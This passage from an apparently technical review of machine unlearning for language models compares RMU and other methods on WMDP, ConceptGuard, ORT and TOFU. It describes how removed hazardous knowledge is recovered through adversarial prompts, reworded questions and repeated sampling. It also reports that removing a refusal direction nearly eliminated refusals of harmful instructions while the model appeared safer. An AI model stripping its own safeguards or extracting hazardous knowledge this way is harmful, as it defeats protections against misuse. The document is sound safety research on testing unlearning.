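Li and colleagues also reported that Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the 122 private biology questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with RMU, which suggests that the public questions are a fair proxy for more sensitive ones. In their tests, linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations identified the right answers only slightly better than chance. On two prompts, automatically optimised text quickly made the original Yi-34B answer, but the unlearned version produced only gibberish.

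Li and colleagues concluded from the probes that RMU does not merely hide the knowledge. That was too strong, since a model can still hold information that a linear probe misses, as the work on erasing gender showed. Two prompts on one model are also very little evidence that RMU resists attack. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, noting that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also report that further training on the cybersecurity texts brought the knowledge back. Later tests have recovered much of the knowledge that RMU and similar methods appeared to have removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which surveys research up to mid-2026, concludes that no family of methods it reviewed achieves true forgetting.

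### The cost to neighbouring subjects

All three models scored much lower in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the targets. This is the most serious side effect, and the MMLU average hides it. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fell to about the level of guessing in virology, although the exam covers introductory material that medical students and nurses need. *ICCU* (2026) describes MMLU as having 57 subjects and about 14,000 questions. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr-7B's loss of 26.5 points in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

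Li and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the retain set. Its Wikipedia articles cover many subjects and do little to help RMU separate safe virology from hazardous virology. The researchers had collected ordinary biology papers and programming texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on texts so similar to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

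The problem also occurs with subjects unrelated to weapons. When the researchers used RMU to make Zephyr-7B unlearn law, its score on the targeted legal subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they made it unlearn economics, its score on the targeted subjects fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while its score on econometrics, which it was also supposed to keep, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

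Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested safe knowledge even closer to the hazardous material. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity on the same topics as WMDP, and tested five unlearning methods on two models. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by about one point and its score on school and college biology by about three, but its score on the new biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. Across all the methods and both models, scores on these questions fell from 98% or more to between 26% and 67%. The model that scored 67% also kept much of the hazardous knowledge, scoring 45.6% on WMDP biology.

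The wording of the new questions may have given some answers away. The original Llama 3 8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly but only 75% of the school and college ones, which is odd because the biology questions were meant to be at expert level. A human expert reviewed the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a fall of 50 points on safe questions is hard to attribute to flawed questions, and it agrees with the virology results from 2024.

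RMU's one advantage in this comparison was in biology, where it withstood adversarial prompts better than the other four methods on both models. On Llama 3 8B, though, it also lowered the MMLU score by 20 points.

Li and colleagues suggested releasing the unlearned model to the public and giving the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Approved specialists could then still use the removed knowledge, but students and anyone else without approval could not. Li and colleagues also thought unlearning suited biology better than cybersecurity, where most knowledge is dual-use and defenders need it as much as attackers do.

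### What else the target vector changes

If any direction will do for the target, a developer could choose one that means something. Dang and colleagues explored this in *Beyond forgetting*, the 2026 study in which removing a "truth" direction from activations made a model less truthful. In another version of their method, they added a direction to the activations on hazardous text. The target for each token was

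h₀(t) + c·v,

where v is a vector of length one that represents a concept. To find v, they trained a linear classifier to separate two sets of prompts, such as true and false answers, and used its weights.

Adding the truth direction lowered Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score in biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 28.2% and raised its truthfulness score from 39.0% to 44.9%. Using a random vector instead lowered the WMDP score to 25.6% but hardly changed the truthfulness score. A direction pointing from negative to positive sentiment made Zephyr-7B classify 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13.3%.

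The results for refusal are the most worrying. Adding a refusal direction to the chat version of Llama 3 8B lowered its WMDP score from 58.7% to 31.8%, but it also made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test, up from 3.8%. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A developer who looked only at the two usual scores, WMDP and MMLU, would have judged this a success, because both are multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of four letters, which doesn't show whether the model refuses to answer.

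Removing the refusal direction instead cut the model's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, while its WMDP score fell to 38.4%. Someone could therefore publish such a model as safer because it had unlearned hazardous biology, even though it had also lost its other safeguards. Dang and colleagues warn about this kind of misuse.

None of the harmless instructions or film reviews were in the forget set, so training had evidently changed how the models handled much more than hazardous text. This is presumably because the retain term protects only activations on Wikipedia articles. Adding a direction sometimes affected tasks other than the intended one, too. A direction for naming a country's capital raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0%, but a direction for naming the language a person speaks lowered accuracy on the capital task to 0.7%.

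Dang and colleagues also explain why a random target usually adds no recognisable behaviour. They prove that for a random direction u and any concept direction v, both of length one and with d numbers each, the inner product u · v lies between −ε and ε with probability at least

1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2),

provided that ε is not too small. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With ε = 0.05, the probability is about 99%, so a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one for truth or refusal.

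The random direction must stay fixed during training. Drawing a new one at every step made the updates cancel out, and the WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%. A random vector can also do harm. In one experiment, Mistral-7B correctly labelled 89.8% of positive reviews before unlearning and 6.1% afterwards, because in 93.2% of cases it no longer gave either label.

This evidence fits suppression of the knowledge better than removal. RMU and related methods fill the activations with a strong signal that overwhelms the original one, and the choice of signal affects how the model then behaves. Dang and colleagues accept that their own versions may only mask the knowledge.

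### RMU against newer methods in 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU's on two small models.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing 12 methods on WMDP. It measures how much each method lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions and on three neighbouring MMLU subjects: virology, college biology and computer security. The table gives the results for six of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of the accuracy before unlearning.

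| Method | Accuracy lost on WMDP | Accuracy lost on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| Negative preference optimization | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO (a simpler version of it) | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| Direct preference optimization | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% |

RMU has the widest gap between the two columns, though the model still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy in subjects it was supposed to retain. Gradient ascent reduced both scores to chance and also damaged general abilities. Three methods not shown in the table changed almost nothing.

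Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how strongly small changes to each weight would affect the loss on a set of texts, and how much unlearning altered this pattern. RMU altered it by 7.05% for hazardous texts, 6.04% for texts from neighbouring fields and 0.24% for Wikipedia articles. RMU was the only method they classed as partly localised on this model, meaning that it changed the pattern most for the hazardous texts. But the margins of error for the first two figures overlap, so the distinction between hazardous and neighbouring texts is weak.

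RMU's effect also depends on the model. On Zephyr-7B, it affected neighbouring texts at least as much as hazardous ones. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the comparison, it barely changed the pattern for any texts. The settings could explain this, since Li and colleagues had used a c of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the two larger models.

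## Removing only the harmful use of a concept

RMU made models worse at the hazardous biology that Li and colleagues wanted to remove, but also at ordinary virology. A better method might do less damage, but Barez and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning cannot fully solve the problem, because the same knowledge can do both good and harm. Some researchers therefore want to keep the concept and unlearn only its harmful use. A model might then explain phishing to a bank's staff but refuse to write a phishing email.

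### The dual-use argument

Barez and colleagues develop their argument over several parts of the paper. Put together, it goes like this:

- A model can assemble a harmful ability from pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own.
- Those pieces, like much openly hazardous knowledge, also serve good purposes.
- A developer who deletes enough to prevent the harm therefore also deletes much that is useful.

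They conclude that unlearning can be one of several safeguards but not a complete solution. They think it suits privacy better, because developers can identify the private data to remove. The paper supports this with examples and reasoning but reports no experiments of its own.

Their example for the claim about assembly is a model that rebuilds a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that a person can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but that removing all of it from a model would go much too far. They add that a formula is not enough to produce the substance.

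Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on harmless facts in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They then used four methods to try to remove single facts from four models. The methods either left enough behind to deduce the fact or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

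This supports the claim for facts that can be deduced from a few others. Planning an attack takes much more than combining two statements about a family, so the result may not apply to dangerous abilities. But the claim should become more plausible as models get better at reasoning.

This supports the conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because removing one well-chosen fact from each supporting chain is enough to block a deduction. Wang and colleagues measured how much their method of choosing these facts helps in unlearning Harry Potter. The table shows their results for Gemma4-31B, using negative preference optimization with a retain term. The middle column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much confidence the model lost in the chains of supporting facts.

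| Facts removed | Loss of supporting chains | Unchanged answers about neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target facts | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| The targets and a smaller, chosen set | 0.583 | 84.4% |

On Gemma, choosing carefully saved most of the neighbouring knowledge but left many chains of deduction usable. The trade-off was much better on Qwen3.5-27B, at 0.883 and 89.1%. How well deductions can be blocked without losing neighbouring knowledge therefore depends a good deal on the model. It probably also depends on how much there is to remove. The average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a field like virology contains far more than 200 facts.

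### Removing only rare facts

Hazardous knowledge can also serve good purposes. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders need detailed information about vulnerabilities. Barez and colleagues add that a model without any information about a vulnerability may fail to recognise and avoid it in new contexts.

Some knowledge has few good uses. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *critique of machine unlearning*, holds that capabilities are almost always dual-use, yet accepts that unlearning might work for rare facts, private data and less popular copyrighted works. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, is more optimistic. If people worry that a model has memorised facts that make bioweapons easier to build, Roger argues, removing those facts would remove the worry. Roger thinks the approach could extend to most skills, because skills also depend on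 information, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. However, harmless Python programs need the same syntax as harmful ones, so removing it would affect both.

Some evidence suggests that narrow removal can work. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a method called JensUn++ lowered a Llama model's score on questions about the Challenger space shuttle disaster from 100% to 0%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.0% to 57.8%, although its score on one group of related questions fell from 44% to 32%. A cruder method also lowered the Challenger score to 0%, but it lowered the score on the related questions to 8%, and 98.2% of the model's answers about the disaster were gibberish.

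Removing rare facts is a good defense when a harmful ability depends on information that a model can't infer and few legitimate users need. Bogen and colleagues suggest the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data with high potential for harm. Removal is much less useful against fraud or disinformation, which rely mostly on common knowledge.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) attributes the failure of unlearning to changes in general representations that harmful and benign abilities share. Its method removes these shared representations before calculating how to change the weights. This can only work if something specific to the harmful ability remains, which seems likely for a rare fact but less likely for a harmful use of common knowledge.

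### Removing information and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues also argue that removing information from a model and preventing certain outputs are different aims, and that neither guarantees the other. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. These included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they did include personal photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw something that looks like him. Conversely, a filter can stop a system from showing something that the model's weights still contain.

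Neither aim controls what people do with the outputs. Someone may already have most of a dangerous recipe and need only one detail that is harmless by itself. Users can also put removed information back into the prompt, and the model may then reason about it as if no unlearning had happened. The WMDP questions don't test for this.

Bogen and colleagues suspect that many people who ask for unlearning really want to prevent certain outputs. Filters may be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers, but they are not enough for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without them.

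### How ConceptGuard pairs harmful and benign uses

To test whether a method prevents only harmful outputs, researchers need harmful and harmless questions about the same subject. *BLUR* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for making the two kinds of question too dissimilar, and reports that even simply combining a question about knowledge to be forgotten with one about knowledge to be retained causes failures. Kale and Harris built their 2026 benchmark, ConceptGuard, from matched pairs.

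They started with a public collection of prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, each paired with a harmful answer from GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a broad concept that also has good uses, leaving out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. Two graduate-level annotators then merged narrow concepts into broader ones and dropped cases they could not settle. This reduced the 6,732 labelled prompts to 2,583, covering 68 concepts. The most common concepts were cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103).

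GPT-5 then wrote a benign question and answer to match each harmful one in subject, length and structure. One cybersecurity pair consists of a request for a program that steals user data and a question about protecting such data. The annotators checked about 15% of the benign texts.

The main measure is contextual separation. One language-model judge rates the harmfulness of the answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1, and another rates the helpfulness of the answers to benign ones. For each concept c,

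Sep(c) = Help(c) − Harm(c),

and the overall score is

Σ w_c · Sep(c),

where w_c is the concept's share of all questions. A model that answers everything perfectly scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that refuses everything also scores 0. To reach 1, it has to help with every benign question and give no harmful help at all.

Because every concept has equal numbers of harmful and benign questions, the overall score reduces to average helpfulness minus average harmfulness, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. Pairing the questions differently would not change the score. The pairing still matters because it makes both sets cover the same subject matter.

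### What the four methods kept and lost

Kale and Harris used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. They fine-tuned each model on the harmful and benign answers, then tried to make it unlearn the harmful ones. They tested SimNPO, RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after making the unwanted tokens less probable.

To measure memorisation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a training answer and compared its continuation with the real one. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-3B:

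| Version | Harmful memorisation | Helpful retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| SimNPO | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| UNDIAL | 0.09 | 0.18 |

All four methods removed most of the harmful memorisation, but gradient ascent and UNDIAL removed almost as much of the benign material. The retention column slightly misrepresents the damage because it measures how closely a model reproduces GPT-5's wording. The gradient ascent model scored better than the original on that measure, but the judge rated its helpfulness at 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the original.

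For contextual separation, Kale and Harris added two reference models. They trained the retain-only model from the original, using the benign answers alone, and trained the other on the benign answers and short refusals of all the harmful prompts. They made these references for only two of the four models.

| Version | Qwen, 3B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 32B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
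| Fine-tuned on both sets | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.34 | not tested | not tested | 0.43 |
| Retain-only | 0.56 | not tested | not tested | 0.62 |

RMU and SimNPO did best, but on the two models with references they reached at most about half the separation of the retain-only model. Small differences in the table mean little. The paper describes its results as averages over three runs in one place and as single runs in another.

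RMU and SimNPO also improved separation on all four models, but the entire gain came from higher helpfulness, which the models had presumably picked up from training on GPT-5's benign answers. Both methods at least doubled the harmfulness score on every model. After RMU, for example, it was 0.22 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.21 on Llama, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 for the originals.

Results also varied by concept. On Qwen-2.5-3B, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for every method, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. On Llama, every method did well on encryption, social engineering and telecommunications but badly on automation, which was among the best-separated concepts for three of the methods on Qwen. Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. All four methods started from the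 same fine-tuned copy of each model, so they may have inherited its strengths and weaknesses.

The experiment also doesn't show how well the methods remove what a model learned in its original training, because the models learned the harmful answers through fine-tuning, shortly before the researchers tried to remove them. The retain-only model had also been through that original training and may have known a great deal about hacking or fraud. Its low harmfulness (0.08 on Qwen and 0.05 on Llama) could simply mean that it kept the safety training of the original chat model.

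The judging adds some uncertainty because GPT-5.4 rated the answers and may give higher ratings to text in the style of GPT-5, which wrote the benign set. That might help explain why the original Llama chat model scored only 0.26 for helpfulness on harmless questions. After Kale and Harris revised the judges' instructions, agreement with the two annotators rose from 0.44 to 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test questions also came from the training answers, and a difference in style between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 could help a model tell harmful material from benign.

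### Whether this is unlearning or refusal

A model can score well on contextual separation without losing any knowledge, simply by recognising and declining harmful requests. Plain refusal training scored higher than all four unlearning methods on both models where Kale and Harris tried it. They present it as a reference rather than a recommendation, because contextual separation doesn't test whether the capability is gone.

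If a harmful question and a benign one need the same facts, a model that can answer one has the knowledge to answer the other. Any difference between its responses must come from how it interprets the request, which is what refusal training teaches. Unlearning can remove the harmful answer and keep the benign one only if the harmful answer needs facts that the benign one doesn't. ConceptGuard probably contains both pairs that need the same facts and pairs that don't, since many of its benign questions are about defence and need somewhat different knowledge from the attack.

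A follow-up study gives more direct evidence. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used ConceptGuard's pairs without first training harmful answers into the models. The method records a model's activations on benign questions and finds the main directions in which they lie. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, then

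P = I − VVᵀ

removes them from any activation vector h. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Training replaces a proposed weight change ΔW with ΔW·P. For an h made up entirely of the protected directions, Ph = 0, so the change has no effect on it. Real benign activations have a small part outside these directions, and the change can still affect that part.

Within this limit, Ronchetti applied gradient ascent to hazardous cybersecurity texts and measured separation, the share of benign questions the model agreed to answer minus the share of harmful ones. On Qwen3.5-4B, separation rose from 0.77 to 0.96, and the model refused no benign questions. But accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model kept nearly all the knowledge that the test measures.

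SmolLM3-3B, which originally agreed to 98.8% of harmful requests, still showed almost no separation. Ronchetti argues that the method makes technical answers less probable and so shifts a model towards refusals it already tends to give. SmolLM3 had almost no such tendency. On Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score did fall substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the hazardous facts.

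*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that current unlearning methods add an inhibitor that works in some contexts, and that further training can switch it off. Bogen and colleagues think that methods for suppressing outputs resemble alignment training more than unlearning. Li, Wang and colleagues use "unlearning" more loosely in *Editing as Unlearning*, treating it as a special case of editing in which a refusal or an empty answer replaces the original information.

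If a model answers or declines depending on the user's apparent intent, "refusal" seems a clearer term than "unlearning" unless tests show that the model has also lost knowledge. Refusal can still be useful, but it depends on judging intent from the words of a request, and a fraudster can ask the same question as a bank's security team. Barez and colleagues suggest that dual-use knowledge needs access controls that take context into account. A developer could, for example, keep the knowledge in a removable module and supply it only to approved users.

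## The same knowledge asked for in other words

A model that seems to have unlearned a fact may still supply it when someone asks in a different way. In the invented example of Maren Ostrow, unlearning one sentence about her home town left the model's answer to a question about the train mostly intact. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured this form-dependence in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, using knowledge about real people and changing only the form of the question.

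### Four ways to ask about Stephen King

Their benchmark, ORT (short for Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test), covers 200 famous people whom the models had learned about in their original training. It asks about each of them in four forms:

- a plain question, such as when Stephen King was born
- a sentence with a blank to fill in
- a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter
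- a plain question that the model must answer one character at a time

The multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge as the blanks, and the spelled-out answers require the same knowledge as the plain questions. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A second set of questions, in the same four forms, tests knowledge the model should keep.

Ye and colleagues tested four common methods. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply to questions about the person with something like "I don't know". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) lower the probability of ordinary passages about the person, without using questions. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The last row shows their own remedy,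 explained below.

| Version | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| DPO | 23.5% | 56.3% | 68.3% | 37.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% | 35.1% |
| Rank-one redirection | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

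Rejection tuning and DPO did not carry over well to other tasks. Rejection tuning cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on plain questions, the form used in training, but by 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 6% on multiple choice. It also cut that probability by 48% on plain questions that the model should still have answered, so the model had partly learned to refuse a type of question. The effect also depended on format in general benchmarks, where both methods hardly changed scores on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU but clearly lowered the score on TriviaQA, which requires the model to write its answer.

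Gradient ascent and NPO worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank prompts as on plain questions, but less well when the answer used tokens that had not appeared as answers in training. They cut the probability of the right answer by 42% to 53% when the model had to give it in the usual way, by about 20% when it had to choose a letter, and by 15% to 17% when it had to spell the answer out.

The multiple-choice figures somewhat overstate the failure. A model that knew nothing about Stephen King would still give the right letter some probability (25% if there were four options), whereas its probability of filling in a blank correctly could fall almost to zero. But 67.4% is far higher than guessing would produce, and this caveat doesn't apply to the spelled-out answers.

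In Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the knowledge it was meant to remove, but also by 72% for knowledge the model was meant to keep, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers.

### Why the answer survives

To say when King was born, a model has to recognise him, retrieve the year and produce the token "1947". Unlearning only has to change the probabilities of the texts used in training, which it can do at the last step by making "1947" less probable in texts about King. When the question is multiple choice, the model can still retrieve the year, match it to an option and answer "A", a token that training never made less probable. Spelling the year out also requires different tokens. Rejection tuning may change even less, since the model only has to learn to start with a refusal. This explanation fits the ORT results well, although scores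 on answers can't show where in the model the change happened.

The outcome can also depend on how the model was trained before unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment on six versions of Llama-3.2-3B with different training sequences. The researchers made each version unlearn one phrasing of an unsafe reply. In four versions, only that phrasing became less probable than a refusal. In the other two, a differently worded reply with the same meaning did too. A developer who checked only the unlearned phrasing could not have told the two outcomes apart.

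More training can make unlearning carry over to reworded questions, but it can also lower accuracy on other questions. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) also trained models on plain questions about famous people and tested them on multiple choice. Unlike in the ORT experiments, they kept training until the model did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice version of the questions. On Gemma-2 2B, accuracy on reworded questions then fell from 82% to between 34% and 46%, close to the 33% expected from guessing at the low end. With gradient ascent, however, accuracy on other questions about famous people fell from 86% to 49%. With a retain term added, it fell only to 78%.

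### Redirecting the name

Ye and colleagues propose a remedy that intervenes before the model retrieves any facts. In the early layers, a model collects information about a person at the last token of the name, and later steps use it to find the answer. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), edits one feed-forward layer so that "Stephen King" produces activations like those for, say, "Donald Trump". The model then answers questions about King with what it knows about Trump.

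The last operation in a feed-forward layer multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights, W. Let k be the average of these activations at the end of King's name, taken over five sentences, and let r be the difference between the layer's average output for Trump and for King. The formula for the change in weights then simplifies to

ΔW = r (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + s), where s = kᵀPk.

P is a projection like the one in Ronchetti's method, and it limits the effect of the edit on ordinary text. The researchers estimate the protected directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. Because the change is a single column multiplied by a single row, it has rank one. For King's name, it moves the layer's output by

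ΔW k = r · s / (1 + s),

so if s is 9, the output moves 90% of the way towards Trump.

The edit needs no training and takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. On Llama 3 it gave the lowest probability of a correct answer in all four forms. On both models, the probability of answers that should be preserved fell by at most 7.8%. The edited model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. Redirecting King to another famous person worked slightly better than redirecting him to an obscure one or to an avocado.

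Despite the paper's title, ROCR's results still depend on the form of the question. It lowered the probability of the right answer by 71% on plain questions but by only 25% on multiple choice, not much more than gradient ascent did. The edit redirects King's name and leaves the weights in later layers unchanged, so the facts about him are presumably still there. A question that leaves out his name, such as who wrote *Carrie*, might well retrieve them. A model that attributes Trump's book to King is also spreading a falsehood about a real person. A variant of ROCR that redirects the name towards a refusal avoids this, but its results varied more between question forms. None of the variants has an obvious use for removing knowledge of a field like virology, which no single name stands for.

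### The fictitious authors of TOFU

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses fictitious authors so that researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten material. GPT-4 invented 200 author biographies and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors. For comparison, they fine-tune another model on only the remaining authors. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tested unlearned effectively.

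The benchmark's main score is forget quality. For each question, researchers calculate a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to incorrect answers and to a reworded correct one. They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of the model never trained on the authors, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) explains that a high value means the two sets of ratios are statistically indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues treat any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

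A forget quality of 0.91 therefore means that the test found no difference, not that 91% of the knowledge is gone. Finding no difference is weak evidence when there are few questions. With the 40 questions about two authors, the distributions would have to be more than 30 percentage points apart somewhere before the p-value fell below 0.05. Forget quality also depends only on the probabilities of answers written in advance, so it doesn't measure what the model writes when asked a question.

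### What adversarial prompts recovered

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested that directly in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Two changed only the prompt, and their forget quality fell to 0.006 or less when there were 20 authors to forget. The other four changed the weights, and the researchers used adversarial prompts to try to recover the forgotten answers from these models. They did this on the smallest task, forgetting two authors, which *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) had found fairly easy by TOFU's own measures.

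Each of the four models gave 320 responses. A language model trained as a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Without unlearning, 87.5% of responses leaked. NPO, its simpler version SimNPO, and AltPO, which rewards plausible alternative answers, all had a forget quality above 0.91, yet 72.8% to 75.3% of their responses leaked. RMU had a forget quality of 0.765, and 84.3% of its responses leaked.

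These percentages are uncertain because the judge sometimes scores responses wrongly. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the response described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist. In the biography they are a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the response 0.739, which counted as a leak. The judge also counted another wrong answer as a leak and missed a real leak, which it scored 0.190. The researchers chose the ten responses to cover different methods and prompts, so the sample can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate.

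Gupta and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and the number of words a response shared with the correct answer. This is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. As Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note in *Leak@k*, a wrong answer often repeats most of the words in the right one, because the fact itself may take up only a small part of the sentence.

Some apparent leaks could also be guesses. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Other responses are much harder to explain as guesses. One named the French literary prize he had won and matched the reference answer almost word for word. Knowledge clearly survived in these models, but it's hard to say how much without knowing how often a model never trained on these authors would appear to leak under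 the same prompts.

### Asking the same question 128 times

The *Leak@k* experiments include that comparison, though for repeated questions rather than adversarial prompts. Most tests of unlearning take only the model's most probable answer. Chat systems usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. If each response either reveals the answer or doesn't, and does so with probability p, then

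leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A fact that appears in 1% of responses has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128.

Unlearning often leaves this kind of opening because an answer has several tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "Port Ellery", and unlearning lowers the probability of "Port" after "Maren Ostrow grew up in" to 0.01 but leaves the probability of "Ellery" after "Port" at 0.98. The most probable answer is now another town, but about one response in a hundred starts with "Port", and nearly all of those continue with "Ellery". Reisizadeh and colleagues found this pattern in unlearned models, which became much more confident about the rest of an answer after its first sensitive token.

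They made Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 TOFU authors and collected 200 responses to each question. Another model judged whether each response implied the correct answer.

| Version | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
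| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

A model that had never seen the authors guessed the right answer to 62.2% of the questions at least once in 128 tries. NPO's 74.5% should therefore be compared with 62.2% rather than zero, which means NPO removed about half of what the model had learned. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scored below the model that had never seen the authors. Models also guessed correctly in tests on news articles. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666, a model retrained without the article gave the correct answer, "669", in at least one of 64 responses.

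RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the partly unlearned model, adds any leaking answers to the forget set and trains again. It almost eliminated leaks on TOFU without lowering the score on the authors to be kept. But RULE goes much too far if the aim is to match a model that never trained on the material, because its model avoids correct answers that guessing would produce. On the news articles, where facts are harder to isolate, it lowered the leakage score at 128 responses only to 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO.

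The measure also counts one correct response among 128 as a leak, although someone who doesn't already know the answer may not be able to pick it out. This objection is weaker for answers that people can check, such as a password. A company that runs its own model can reduce the risk by allowing only the most probable tokens, and with such a setting, leakage on TOFU hardly rose as the number of responses increased. But people who download an open-weight model choose the setting themselves. Even a leakage score of zero wouldn't show that the knowledge had been removed, because Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, could read answers from inside models that no longer gave them.

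### Translating the question

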